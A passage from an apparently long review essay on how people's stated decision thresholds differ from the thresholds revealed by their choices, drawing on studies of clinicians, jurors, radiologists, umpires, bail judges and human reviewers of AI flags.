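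| Possible tuberculous meningitis | 51.4% | 0% |

A clinician who states 50% for "tuberculosis" but decides like this has a gap of plus 30 points for a stable patient in hospital and minus 47 for an unstable one. Averaging the two would suggest she is only slightly laxer than she says. The comparison is across different clinicians, and the thresholds for stable patients may be inflated because participants could also order a test, which a stable patient can usually wait for. But the differences are so large that a single stated number could hardly describe anyone who decides this way, so it would be better to ask these doctors how probable the disease must be in a particular kind of patient.

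Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, came closer to measuring stated and revealed thresholds in the same people. Their 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, considered three patients who might have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The probability of a clot was 50% each time, but the benefit of treatment relative to its harm varied. The participants marked on a scale how much they would regret failing to treat a patient who had a clot, and how much they would regret treating one who didn't. The usual formula converts the ratio of these two answers into a threshold for each participant. This stated threshold is indirect because it comes from what the participants said about errors.

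| Benefit of treatment relative to harm | Median threshold from regret | Doctors who treated | Decisions that matched the doctor's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | 41 of 41 | 37 of 41 |
| Intermediate | 24% | 40 of 41 | 38 of 41 |
| Low | 51% | 16 of 41 | 31 of 41 |

Most of the matches could have occurred even with a large gap between stated and revealed thresholds. For example, a doctor with a regret threshold of 16% who treats at a 50% probability of a clot would match even if her revealed threshold were 45%. The last row is more informative because the typical threshold there was almost the same as the probability of a clot, so a small gap could reverse the decision. Three-quarters of the doctors still acted as their answers implied, compared with about half expected by chance. The size of any doctor's gap can't be determined, because each doctor made only one decision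 per level of benefit, always at 50%.

These doctors also considered three patients whose leukaemia might return. Across all six cases, their decisions matched their own regret thresholds 76% of the time and the thresholds that researchers had calculated from published evidence 68% of the time. The calculation favoured treatment in every case, yet 25 of the 41 doctors declined to treat the patient for whom treating a clot had little benefit. These doctors would seem inconsistent if compared only with the calculated optimum, but most were following the values they had expressed.

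### What people say matters to them

A larger body of research covers whether people know which evidence sways them. In policy capturing, a person judges many cases that differ in several respects, or cues. The researcher fits a regression to the judgements to estimate each cue's weight, then compares these weights with the ones the person reports. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarises this literature, which goes back to the 1970s, as showing that self-insight is "real but partial and depends on how it is measured". The weights may match poorly because people don't know what influences them, because they judge inconsistently, or because the researcher's cues aren't the qualities they had in mind.

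The weights a reviewer gives to different cues determine which flagged threats seem 70% likely to be real, and her threshold determines whether 70% is enough for her to act. She could be quite wrong about her weights and still act at exactly the probability she states. For example, she might think that how specific a threat is matters most to her, when the user's history does. Poor self-insight about weights makes a gap between her stated and revealed thresholds more believable, but it isn't evidence of one.

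Two recent studies make this kind of comparison for judgements about AI or judgements meant for AI to use. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people's moral choices are stable enough to train an AI on. More than 400 people each completed three to five sessions, choosing 60 times per session which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. The researchers asked people who finished all five sessions to score and rank how much each feature had influenced them, so they could compare these reports with weights fitted to the choices.

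The main results show why such comparisons are hard to interpret. When the same pair of patients came up again, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, and more often for pairs with more trade-offs. No description of a person's policy, however honest, could match all of those choices. The people with the most consistent answers also changed systematically, relying more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. A report they gave at the end could be accurate about the fifth session but wrong about the first. The same problem would arise if researchers compared a threshold that a reviewer stated in December with that reviewer's decisions over the whole year.

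Chen and colleagues studied what people reward in AI systems' answers, using an existing dataset called PRISM. In it, 1,396 people rated how important seven qualities were to them, including factual accuracy, safety and creativity. Each person then held several conversations in which up to four language models answered the same opening prompt, and scored the answers from 1 to 100. If people act on their stated priorities, those who care more about accuracy should reward accurate answers more.

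Whether people's stated priorities matched what they rewarded depended on how Chen and colleagues measured each quality. They first used features of the text, such as the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words for factual content. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority rewarded the matching feature by only 0.09 points more, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of how accurate, safe or creative each model was, the difference was 0.93 points and clearly significant. The participants and their stated priorities were the same both times, but most of the text features were poor measures of what people meant. The density of figures and capitalised words, for instance, was almost unrelated to whether people found an answer factual.

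People also scored longer answers higher, by 5.6 points for each standard deviation of length, although the survey never mentioned length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in comments on their other conversations gave length less weight, but people's general priorities didn't predict how much weight they gave it. Even the most useful personal information improved the accuracy of predicting individual choices by only 0.13 percentage points.

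For thresholds, the parallel mistake is to use a classifier's score as the probability when a reviewer's stated 70% refers to her own judgement.

### Reviewers of AI flags

None of these studies measured both stated and revealed thresholds in people who review AI flags. The study of radiologists who worked with CheXpert's predictions came closest. The radiologists gave probabilities and made decisions, but no stated threshold was reported. The testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment gave neither a stated threshold nor a probability.

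Mock jurors acted on weaker evidence than they said they required, but reviewers of AI flags may not. The jurors began with a demanding legal standard, so most of the room for error was below it. If people's thresholds drift towards the middle of the scale whatever they say, a reviewer who states 10% will tend to act only at a higher probability, the reverse of the jurors' gap. She would then dismiss real problems that by her own account she should act on. People can act at low probabilities, however. The clinicians in Boyles's study had a threshold of 3.4% for unstable hospital patients, when the alternative was to leave a possibly fatal infection untreated.

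## Why reviewers' thresholds move without their noticing

A reviewer can state a threshold in January and act on a different one by June, with no change in policy. She may now want a different degree of certainty, be misjudging how probable the problems are, or have stopped looking closely. All three change her revealed threshold if a researcher takes the probabilities from outcomes, but only the first is a change in her standard. The studies in this section cover students, online volunteers, radiologists, public-health staff and tennis umpires. Researchers recorded these people's decisions but did not ask them to restate a threshold along the way, so the evidence that people don't notice the change is mostly indirect.

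### When real problems become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while students who kept seeing 50% didn't change. The same thing happened with threatening faces and with research proposals that participants judged as if on an ethics committee. As unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

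Telling students in advance that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent the shift. In another experiment, the researchers told some students to give the same answer whenever a dot came up again. They gave others the same instruction and offered them $10 if they were among the five most consistent. Both groups still shifted. The money may have helped a little, because the regression coefficient for the shift was about 30% smaller in the group offered money than among students given no instruction, but about 27% larger in the group given only the instruction. The students who shifted despite the offer probably didn't notice, although some may have noticed and been unable to stop.

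The students could see each dot clearly, so no probability was involved. Their idea of "blue" had widened. A reviewer's idea of "threat" could widen in the same way. She might act only when she is 70% sure that a message is a threat, as she says she does, while "threat" has come to include messages she would have called jokes a year earlier. Her own ratings would show no gap between her stated and revealed thresholds, but someone who applied the original definition to the same decisions would find that her threshold had fallen.

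The direction of the shift depends on whether people learn when they are wrong. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task online and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, participants again called more of the ambiguous dots blue. With feedback after every dot, they called fewer dots blue. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and try to compensate, whereas those with feedback notice that most of their errors are now false positives.

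The widening is also less universal than the first experiments suggested. In a second task, with rounded and bumpy shapes, Lyu and colleagues found no widening among participants who had already done a round with feedback. They also cite a study in which fingerprint examiners became stricter with feedback and didn't shift without it. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite findings that the effect depends on social context. Reviewers who rarely learn how their cases turned out are most like the participants without feedback, so they may become more lenient as real problems become rarer. Nobody has shown this for AI flags.

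Psychologists have known about the stricter shift for much longer, from studies of searches for rare targets. In a simulated baggage check that Lyu and colleagues describe, people missed considerably more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%. A person with a fixed threshold should demand more evidence when problems are rare, so the extra misses don't by themselves show that people's thresholds rose. The table shows four ways a hypothetical reviewer might respond when the base rate in her queue falls from 50% to 10%. Her d' is 2, and at first she acts on anything more likely than not to be real.

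| Response to the lower base rate | Criterion (c) | Real problems acted on | Harmless cases acted on | Revealed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts weaker evidence | −0.25 | 89% | 23% | 6% |
| Requires the same evidence | 0 | 84% | 16% | 10% |
| Becomes somewhat stricter | 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 23% |
| Becomes strict enough to keep her threshold | 1.1 | 46% | 2% | 50% |

The reviewer who becomes somewhat stricter misses 31% of the real problems, up from 16%, so a manager would probably say she had raised her standard. But measured against the true base rate, her threshold has fallen from 50% to 23%. The reviewer who requires the same evidence as before may not know that the base rate has changed. If she still thinks half her cases are real, she believes she is acting at a 50% threshold, and her mistake is in estimating the probability.

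Less effort also explains some of the missed targets. In the feedback condition, participants sometimes failed to identify even the bluest dots as blue, which a stricter criterion for doubtful dots would explain poorly. They also answered about 31 milliseconds faster when blue dots were rare. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people may both demand more evidence and stop examining each item sooner.

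These shifts can be large. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports that readers flagged 34% of 758 examinations in ordinary screening, but 59% of the same examinations in a set where half the women had cancer. In the cancer-rich set, readers flagged 84% of the cancers, up from 64%, and 33% of the healthy women, up from 4.5%. By the signal detection formulas, the threshold c fell from 0.67 to −0.28, so much weaker signs in the image were enough for a flag. Nobody had told the readers how common cancer was, and the paper attributes the shift to their gradually realising it and subconsciously adjusting.

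In terms of probability, their threshold went up. If one woman in 200 has cancer in ordinary screening, the original readers flagged an examination once cancer was about 2% likely, while the readers of the cancer-rich set flagged one at about 40%. Readers who had kept the 2% threshold would have flagged about 98% of the healthy women. Cancer was so much more common in the cancer-rich set that readers could lower their criterion a long way and still have a far higher probability threshold.

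The comparison has several weaknesses as evidence about standards. Different radiologists read the images the second time, without earlier mammograms or the patient's history, and d' fell from 2.05 to 1.42. No woman would undergo further tests because of a flag in the study, so a false positive did less harm than in a clinic. The figures are consistent with a correct change in belief about how common cancer was, together with some change in the harm done by errors. They don't show that any radiologist's standard for how sure to be before flagging an image had drifted.

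### Thresholds that stop short of the optimum

When the costs of errors change, people usually adjust their criterion too little. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) call this pattern "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the likelihood ratio at which a person acts. They cite examples from factory inspection, the reading of dental X-rays and the detection of military targets.

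Suppose that half the cases are real and a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive. A reviewer should act unless the evidence favours "harmless" by at least nine to one, so her threshold should be a 10% chance that the case is real. If she starts at even odds and moves only halfway to nine to one on a logarithmic scale, she acts at three to one, or 25%. If a false positive is instead nine times as bad as a miss, the same partial adjustment gives her a threshold of 75% when it should be 90%. Low thresholds end up too high and high ones too low, as they did among the mock jurors whose verdicts barely followed their stated strictness.

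People also adjust their criterion too little in response to alerts. In an example from Meyer and Kuchar, an alert catches 79% of real problems and wrongly flags 42% of harmless cases. Half the cases are real, and a false positive is half as bad as a miss, so the optimal threshold is 33% whether or not the alert sounds. The alert raises the probability of a problem to 65% before the user has looked at anything else, and silence lowers it to 27%. The user should therefore need much less evidence of her own after an alert than after silence. If she adjusts her criterion only half as much as she should, her revealed threshold is 41% for flagged cases and 23% for unflagged ones.

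That user would look stricter about flags than about everything else, though she may just be underestimating how informative the alert is. Adjusting too little to the consequences of errors is better evidence of a misplaced threshold, because learning that a miss is serious gives a person no reason to think a problem more or less likely. Meyer and Kuchar also report the opposite error, in which participants in a simulated production task kept responding to warnings unrelated to the state of the system.

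Raising the stakes equally for both kinds of error should not change the optimal threshold, because the error-cost ratio stays the same. *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) had 85 online workers judge whether hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some received fixed pay, while others lost part of a bonus for every wrong answer, whichever kind of error it was. Workers who could lose their bonus changed 16.3% of their judgements after seeing the advice, compared with 11.6% for those on fixed pay, but accuracy was close to chance in both groups, at 49% and 48%. The pressure seems to have changed how people used the advice, but the study gives no sign that it changed how sure they wanted to be.

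*Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* describes an experiment in which participants judged which of two factories they were visiting from the televisions and telephones they saw. When the television factory was the undesirable one, participants who felt threatened needed a smaller proportion of televisions to conclude that they were in it. Threat made no such difference when that factory was the desirable one. A reviewer who feels threatened by the material she reads might similarly act on weaker signs of danger, because she fears a miss more or because the same signs now make danger seem more probable. Her needing less evidence doesn't by itself show which explanation is right.

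### What an AI recommendation changes

An AI's recommendation may affect how much evidence a reviewer considers sufficient. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) illustrate this with two forensic analysts who identify the same suspect. One starts from an AI's suggested match, and the other uses a tool that helps him explore the evidence but recommends nothing. Benk and Miller argue that the first analyst mixes up her judgement of the recommendation with her judgement of the case, so she accepts weaker evidence for a match without knowing it.

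Their experiment tested this with word puzzles. The 290 participants, recruited online in Britain, looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. People working alone had a criterion of about 1.16, meaning they were very reluctant to say a theme was present. A plain recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation did not significantly change the criterion. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, which is why Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias.

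However, a participant's criterion can fall without her lowering her standard. Suppose a participant working alone has a d' of 1 and a criterion of 1.16. She now copies the AI on one puzzle in ten and decides the others exactly as before. If the AI is equally accurate when a theme is present and when it is absent, her overall criterion falls to 0.99, while her d' falls only to 0.92. The 0.17 drop in her criterion is almost as large as the whole effect of the plain recommendation. Participants who saw plain recommendations were also the fastest, at 29 seconds per puzzle, compared with 49 seconds for those who explored the evidence. Less effort therefore explains the result about as well as a changed threshold does.

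Recommendations can also make people stricter about what they flag. When the mammography readers saw the cancer-rich set again at least six weeks later, this time with an AI's assessments, their flagging rate fell from 59% to 46%. The researchers had calibrated the AI for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and it flagged only 36% of the examinations alone. Across the two reading positions, readers changed 168 assessments from positive to negative and only 6 from negative to positive. After consensus discussions, they found 16 cancers they had previously missed but missed 39 they had previously found. Here too the AI's assessments moved people towards its cut-off, and they may have changed their minds about the images without changing how sure they wanted to be before flagging an examination.

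Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an experiment with a fixed decision threshold. In its first stage, 1,501 people each checked 30 factual statements. For each one, they saw an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, could search the web, and then gave their own estimate on a slider. The software classified the statement as true if the participant's estimate was above 50%. Any failure to follow the AI must therefore have come from participants' beliefs or effort.

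Such failures were common. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, participants would have been right more often if they had followed it. The researchers attribute this mainly to overconfidence. They estimate that correcting people's excessive faith in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would add only 0.1 points. In the earlier experiment with CheXpert, by contrast, professional radiologists gave the AI too little weight but didn't overrate themselves.

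Overconfidence of this kind can produce a threshold gap even in a reviewer who follows her stated threshold perfectly. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false and 16% of those they rated as certainly true. A reviewer with equally poor judgement and a threshold of 10% would dismiss every case she rated at zero, although 29% of them were real. One with a threshold of 95% would still be wrong about 16% of the cases she felt certain were real. Judged by outcomes, both reviewers' thresholds would appear closer to the middle than the ones they state. Sluggishness about costs would have the same effect.

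Participants also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it gave a 50% probability of being true. In the second stage, showing people the AI's probabilities lowered three measures of effort by 9% to 11%, but Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that this drop did little harm to the quality of people's own information.

Under-response doesn't go away when the AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o, which classified 73% of the statements correctly. The researchers calculate that people shown probabilities from a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, would be right 83.0% of the time, while the model alone was right 86.4%.

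### When there are too many flags

Reviewers who get too many flags may stop using them altogether. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening at Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that collects health data from across the United States. Its reviewers look for outbreaks and reporting errors. When a statistical alert system gave them tens of thousands of alerts a day, they abandoned it and inspected the data by hand, guided by intuition and what they had heard on the news. They then missed important events, especially in smaller regions.

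The alerts had also made it hard to decide when to stop, because after a run of uninteresting ones the reviewers couldn't tell whether the day was calm or somebody had set the alert's cut-off badly. The team eventually replaced the alerts with an AI that ranks data points by how unusual they are, and reports that reviewers worked 54 times as efficiently as with the older methods.

Joshi and colleagues' account is about effort, and they didn't measure anyone's threshold. A researcher who has only the decisions could easily confuse a change in effort with a change in threshold. Suppose the reviewer from earlier, whose decisions fit a threshold of 40%, now opens only 60% of her flags, whatever their probability, and lets the rest lapse. She still applies the same standard to every flag she opens, but the probability at which she is equally likely to act or dismiss rises to 67%. If she opens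 fewer than half, she is more likely to dismiss a flag than to act on it at every probability, so she has no revealed threshold at all.

Something similar probably happened to the testers who rejected fewer dangerous commands the longer they worked with Claude Code. Records of which flags a reviewer opened, and for how long, would help distinguish inattention from strictness. Reviewers may also be able to report inattention, since those at Delphi knew they had given up on the alerts, but a person whose idea of "blue" has widened may not know it has.

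### When somebody checks the decision

Tennis offers unusually good evidence on what happens when a machine can overturn a person's decision. From 2006, professional players could challenge a line call, and the camera system Hawk-Eye would show the whole stadium where the ball landed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' original calls in 109 matches without challenges and 589 with them. Hawk-Eye had recorded the balls in both sets of matches, so the researchers knew which calls were wrong even when nobody challenged them.

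Officials became more reluctant to call a close ball out. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. If calling a ball out counts as acting, the officials' revealed threshold for acting went up.

The rules of tennis give a plausible reason for calling doubtful balls in. When Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was out, the point is normally over and the challenger wins it. But a mistaken "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

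Reduced effort is unlikely to explain the shift. If officials had relied on Hawk-Eye to catch their mistakes, they should have made more of them, but their error rate for balls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, a difference that could be chance. A change in officials' beliefs is harder to rule out. Before challenges, they called in only 43% of balls within 20 mm of the line, which Almog and colleagues note fits research on how people misperceive moving objects. Replays may have taught officials that balls that look slightly out are often in. With challenges, the share they called in rose gradually to 49%, as one would expect if they were learning.

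Officials' behaviour within matches favours the rules-based explanation, though not decisively. After Hawk-Eye overturned a call, officials shifted their later close calls away from the error they had just made. This shift was 8.9 points larger after a mistaken "out" call than after a mistaken "in" call. If officials were only learning where balls land, they might respond about equally to both errors, unless they already knew which way they tended to err. Almog and colleagues also cite 2026 baseball research in which players' challenges shifted umpires' thresholds within games.

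The main comparison wasn't randomised, and the tournaments with challenges differed from those without. When the researchers compared only tournaments observed under both systems, their measure of the shift fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. A leading tennis official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. The official threshold therefore seems to have stayed the same while the revealed one moved, but the data can't show whether the umpires noticed the change.

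Organisations that review AI flags often check bans and dismissals unequally. If users can appeal against a ban but nobody re-examines dismissed flags, reviewers have a reason to want more evidence before banning, even if the written standard and their stated threshold stay the same. Regular audits of dismissed flags, with consequences for misses, would give them a reason to ban on less evidence.

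## What happens when a threshold is written down

An organisation that wants its reviewers to use one threshold can put it in a policy, state it as a percentage or build it into the software. Most research on whether this works has used mock jurors. The loan specialists and bail judges described later in this section are more like reviewers of AI flags, because they had an algorithm's assessment of each case.

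### Numbers and words in jury instructions

American courts use three main standards of proof, which are, from most lenient to strictest, the preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If jurors follow these standards, plaintiffs with the same evidence should win less often as the standard rises. Kagehiro's 1990 review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, covers experiments that tested this. When jurors read the standards in legal words alone, their verdicts did not follow the intended pattern. When they read the standards as probabilities, with or without the legal words, plaintiffs won less often as the standard got stricter. Kagehiro's explanation is that a percentage, unlike a phrase, has a clear position between 0 and 100.

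Jurors can respond to a written threshold without adopting it. Suppose three groups are told to find for the plaintiff only if they are at least 50%, 70% or 90% sure, but they actually do so at 60%, 65% and 70%. Plaintiffs would win less often as the instruction got stricter, as they did in the experiments, but the first group's threshold would be 10 points above its instruction and the last group's would be 20 points below.

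Later results are mixed. In *Determinations of mental retardation*, 139 students read a transcript and decided whether a defendant had an intellectual disability. Both the standard of proof and whether it came with a number affected their decisions. But Glöckner and Engel (2013), in *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?*, found that ordinary American instructions, which state the standard in words, also moved conviction rates in the intended direction. They compared preponderance with reasonable doubt, the two standards furthest apart, so jurors may have found them easier to distinguish than a set of three.

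*Reasonable Doubt Instructions* (Au, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, tested a 91% threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt, which follows from Blackstone's ratio. Au says several judges have endorsed this number, including Justice Blackmun of the US Supreme Court. The 704 participants read about an armed robbery and gave a verdict. Some were given the usual verbal instruction and others were given the number. Those given the number did not understand or apply the standard any more consistently.

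This contradicts Kagehiro's review less than it seems to, because people can use a number to tell a strict standard from a lenient one and still disagree about a particular case. If everyone in Au's study had applied a 91% threshold exactly, and their ratings of the robber's guilt had been spread evenly from 60% to 100%, about 22% would have convicted and 78% would have acquitted on the same evidence.

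A written threshold is only useful if people's probability estimates respond to the evidence, and they don't always. Glöckner and Engel greatly changed the probabilities stated in the evidence but kept the other facts the same, and conviction rates did not change. A reviewer with a written threshold of 70% might treat a flag the same way whether the classifier gives it a probability of 60% or 90%.

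In *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, McKinlay (2017) tested whether law students would decide a civil case correctly more often if "more probable than not" also came with the figure 51%. The 67 students were given evidence that made liability 70%, 51% or 50.01% likely, and McKinlay concluded that such evidence "still defies correct liability assignment". The students may have been reluctant to hold anyone liable on a statistic alone. The 51% figure was also slightly wrong, because a probability of 50.01% is more probable than not but falls short of 51%.

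Stating a threshold as a number prevents some misreadings. In *Adjusting Legal Standards*, Lavie, Ganor and Feldman asked 183 Israelis how confident a judge must be to find one side's version more probable. The average answer was 81%. Their main experiments tested whether people adjust the standard to suit a verdict they have already reached. Participants decided whether a lawsuit should go ahead and later, with more information, whether the plaintiff should win. After each decision, they gave the threshold they thought the law required.

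At the final decision, participants changed their view of the evidence instead of the threshold. Those who ruled for the plaintiff rated the plaintiff's case as stronger than they had at first, and those who ruled against rated it as weaker. The second group even reported a slightly lower threshold than the first, which made their verdict harder to justify. At the earlier stage, some signs suggested that people adjusted the threshold to fit. If reviewers behave like this, writing the threshold down fixes a number they weren't changing anyway. A reviewer who has already decided to ban a user can meet any written threshold by rating the case as a little stronger.

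A good argument for writing the threshold as a number is that the writer has to decide how much worse one error is than the other, which a phrase lets them avoid. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* proposes that courts define reasonable doubt as the standard that minimises the expected harm from wrongful convictions and acquittals, and give jurors the resulting percentage. But a number is easier to attack. An eyewitness in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* put her certainty at seven or eight out of ten. Her testimony would probably have caused less trouble on appeal if she had said she was "sure".

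### Asking about the rule or about the facts

People's decisions under the same written rule depend on what they are asked about it. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. Paid online workers judged 2,000 images or comments for each code.

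For every item, 20 people answered a descriptive question and 20 others answered a normative one. The descriptive group said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a person ticked any of them. The normative group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

The descriptive answers produced more violations than the other method under all four codes, though logically the two should find equally many. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. It was largest where the facts were debatable. Among the meals on which the descriptive group disagreed most, 63% received significantly different judgements from the two groups. Telling the descriptive group what the judgement was about, for example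 whether clothes would suit an office, didn't remove the difference.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who only describe something treat both kinds of error as equally bad, while people who judge a violation worry more about accusing someone wrongly. Under the threshold formula, the first group would tick a feature if they thought it at least 50% likely to be present. If the second group thought a wrongful accusation twice as bad as a missed violation, they would need to be at least 67% sure. This explanation is plausible, but nobody in the study gave a probability, so we can't confirm it from the data.

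Some of the difference may arise because the researchers counted an item as a violation if a person in the descriptive group ticked even one feature. If a person wrongly ticks each of three features 5% of the time, about 14% of harmless items will get at least one tick. Someone who judges the rule as a whole makes one decision, so has fewer chances to go wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because the normative group also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often. However, people who had just said a meal was acceptable had little reason to tick "high sugar content" afterwards.

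The choice of question matters for AI flags because developers train classifiers on such answers. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels, then tested them against normative judgements. Those trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. The researchers strongly suspect that training on descriptive labels is standard practice, since such labels are cheap and widely available, but companies disclose too little for them to be certain.

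A classifier trained this way can give misleading scores even if it predicts its labels perfectly. Suppose it gives a dog photo a score of 0.6 because 60% of people would tick a prohibited feature. Based on the average difference for that code, perhaps only 40% to 45% would say the dog broke the rule. A reviewer who judges whether the rule was broken will dismiss many such flags. A manager who compares those decisions with the scores may conclude that the reviewer is too strict, when the classifier was trained to predict answers to a different question.

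Balagopalan and colleagues treat the normative labels as correct because they want the machine to reproduce human judgements of violations, but those labels aren't automatically better. An organisation that considers a missed threat much worse than a false alarm might prefer the extra flags, although it would do better to get them by lowering the cut-off, because it can then see how many it is adding.

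### Showing only which side of the line a case is on

A designer can also build a threshold into what the reviewer sees. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications. One group worked without AI and another saw an AI's score for how likely the applicant was to repay. Three more groups learned only whether the score was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%. Each correct decision earned 10 cents, whether it was an approval or a denial. Wrongly approving a loan was therefore as bad as wrongly denying one, so the optimal threshold for approval was a 50% chance of repayment.

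The specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50% were the most accurate. They beat the group without AI by 6 percentage points and the group that saw the full score by 4, although the full score contains more information. They also decided about 7% faster than the full-score group.

Less information can help people who give the AI too little weight. Suppose a loan specialist has a bad feeling about an application and denies it after seeing that the AI's score is 55%. If she knew only that the score was above 50%, she might approve the loan, because the score could just as well be 95%. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would also have approved it.

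These specialists had nothing useful to add to the AI's score, because their own impressions did not improve predictions of repayment. A reviewer who understands a joke or a regional expression that the classifier missed does have something useful to add. Dreyfuss and Hoong also note that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found no benefit in their fact-checking experiment from replacing the full score with coarser categories.

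The cut-off also imposes the designer's view of how bad each error is on every reviewer. In real lending, a default may well cost more than a good loan earns. If it costs four times as much, a bank should approve only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying. A specialist who knew this could not act on it if the screen showed only "above 50%", because applicants at 55% and 95% would look the same to her. Her decisions would also reveal little about her own threshold.

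Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing the best cut-off for each specialist would move the cut-off away from 50% for about 45% of them and raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. A different cut-off can compensate for a specialist's tendency to rely too much or too little on the AI, so it wouldn't mean that these specialists had different values.

### Kentucky's default

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. A court officer gave each arrested person a score from 0 to 24 for the risk of missing court or being arrested again. The officer then telephoned a judge, who could hear whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above), but not the score. From June 2011, a new law set a written threshold by recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges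 could override this recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

The recommendation was far more lenient than the judges had been. It covered low- and moderate-risk cases, which were about 90% of the total, but before the law, judges had decided against money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that to match the judges' earlier rate, the cutoff for the recommendation would have had to be a score of 4 instead of 14.

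A score of 4 reproduces only the number of people the judges released on these terms. It isn't quite their revealed threshold, because they were clearly responding to much besides the score. They had required money from about 40% of people with a score of zero, and none from 18% of those with a score of 13.

After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk cases without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. High-risk cases showed no similar rise. Some of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, which the law now required them to consider. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself made release without money bail 30% to 40% more likely for people just below the cut-off. This is an increase of only 5 or 6 percentage points, because the starting rate was 16%.

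If judges had always followed the recommendation, the rise would have been 69 points instead of 15. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released before trial on any terms rose only from 63% to 67%. Full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. The two results are compatible because some defendants released without paying would previously have paid for their release.

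Judges could already learn the risk level before the law, so the recommendation told them little about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that judges changed their decisions because the recommendation shifts part of the blame for a bad release to the legislature. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, people can see a judge's mistake if a released defendant commits a crime, but not if a detained one would have behaved well.

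Suppose a judge thinks a release that goes wrong is four times as bad for her as requiring money bail unnecessarily. She will require bail whenever the risk is above 20%. If the recommendation halves her blame for a release that goes wrong, the ratio falls to two to one and her threshold rises to 33%. This would be a real change in her standard, unlike many of the shifts in the previous section, because her estimates of risk haven't changed.

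Albright's results fit this account, but judges may instead have thought they should do what the legislature wanted, or found it easier not to give a reason. The evidence against a pure information effect is stronger, because release without money bail also rose by about 15 points for people with minor charges and no risk factors. These people were obviously low-risk, so judges could hardly have learned anything from the label.

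### Written instructions or example choices

A person who wants an AI to decide for them can tell it their standard or show it their past decisions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods with 267 American adults recruited online, using choices between lotteries rather than decisions about flags. Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. The AI's choices could determine their bonus, so they had good reason to write the instructions carefully. They later made 13 new choices themselves, and the researchers checked how many of these Claude Opus 4.5 could predict.

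| What the AI received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
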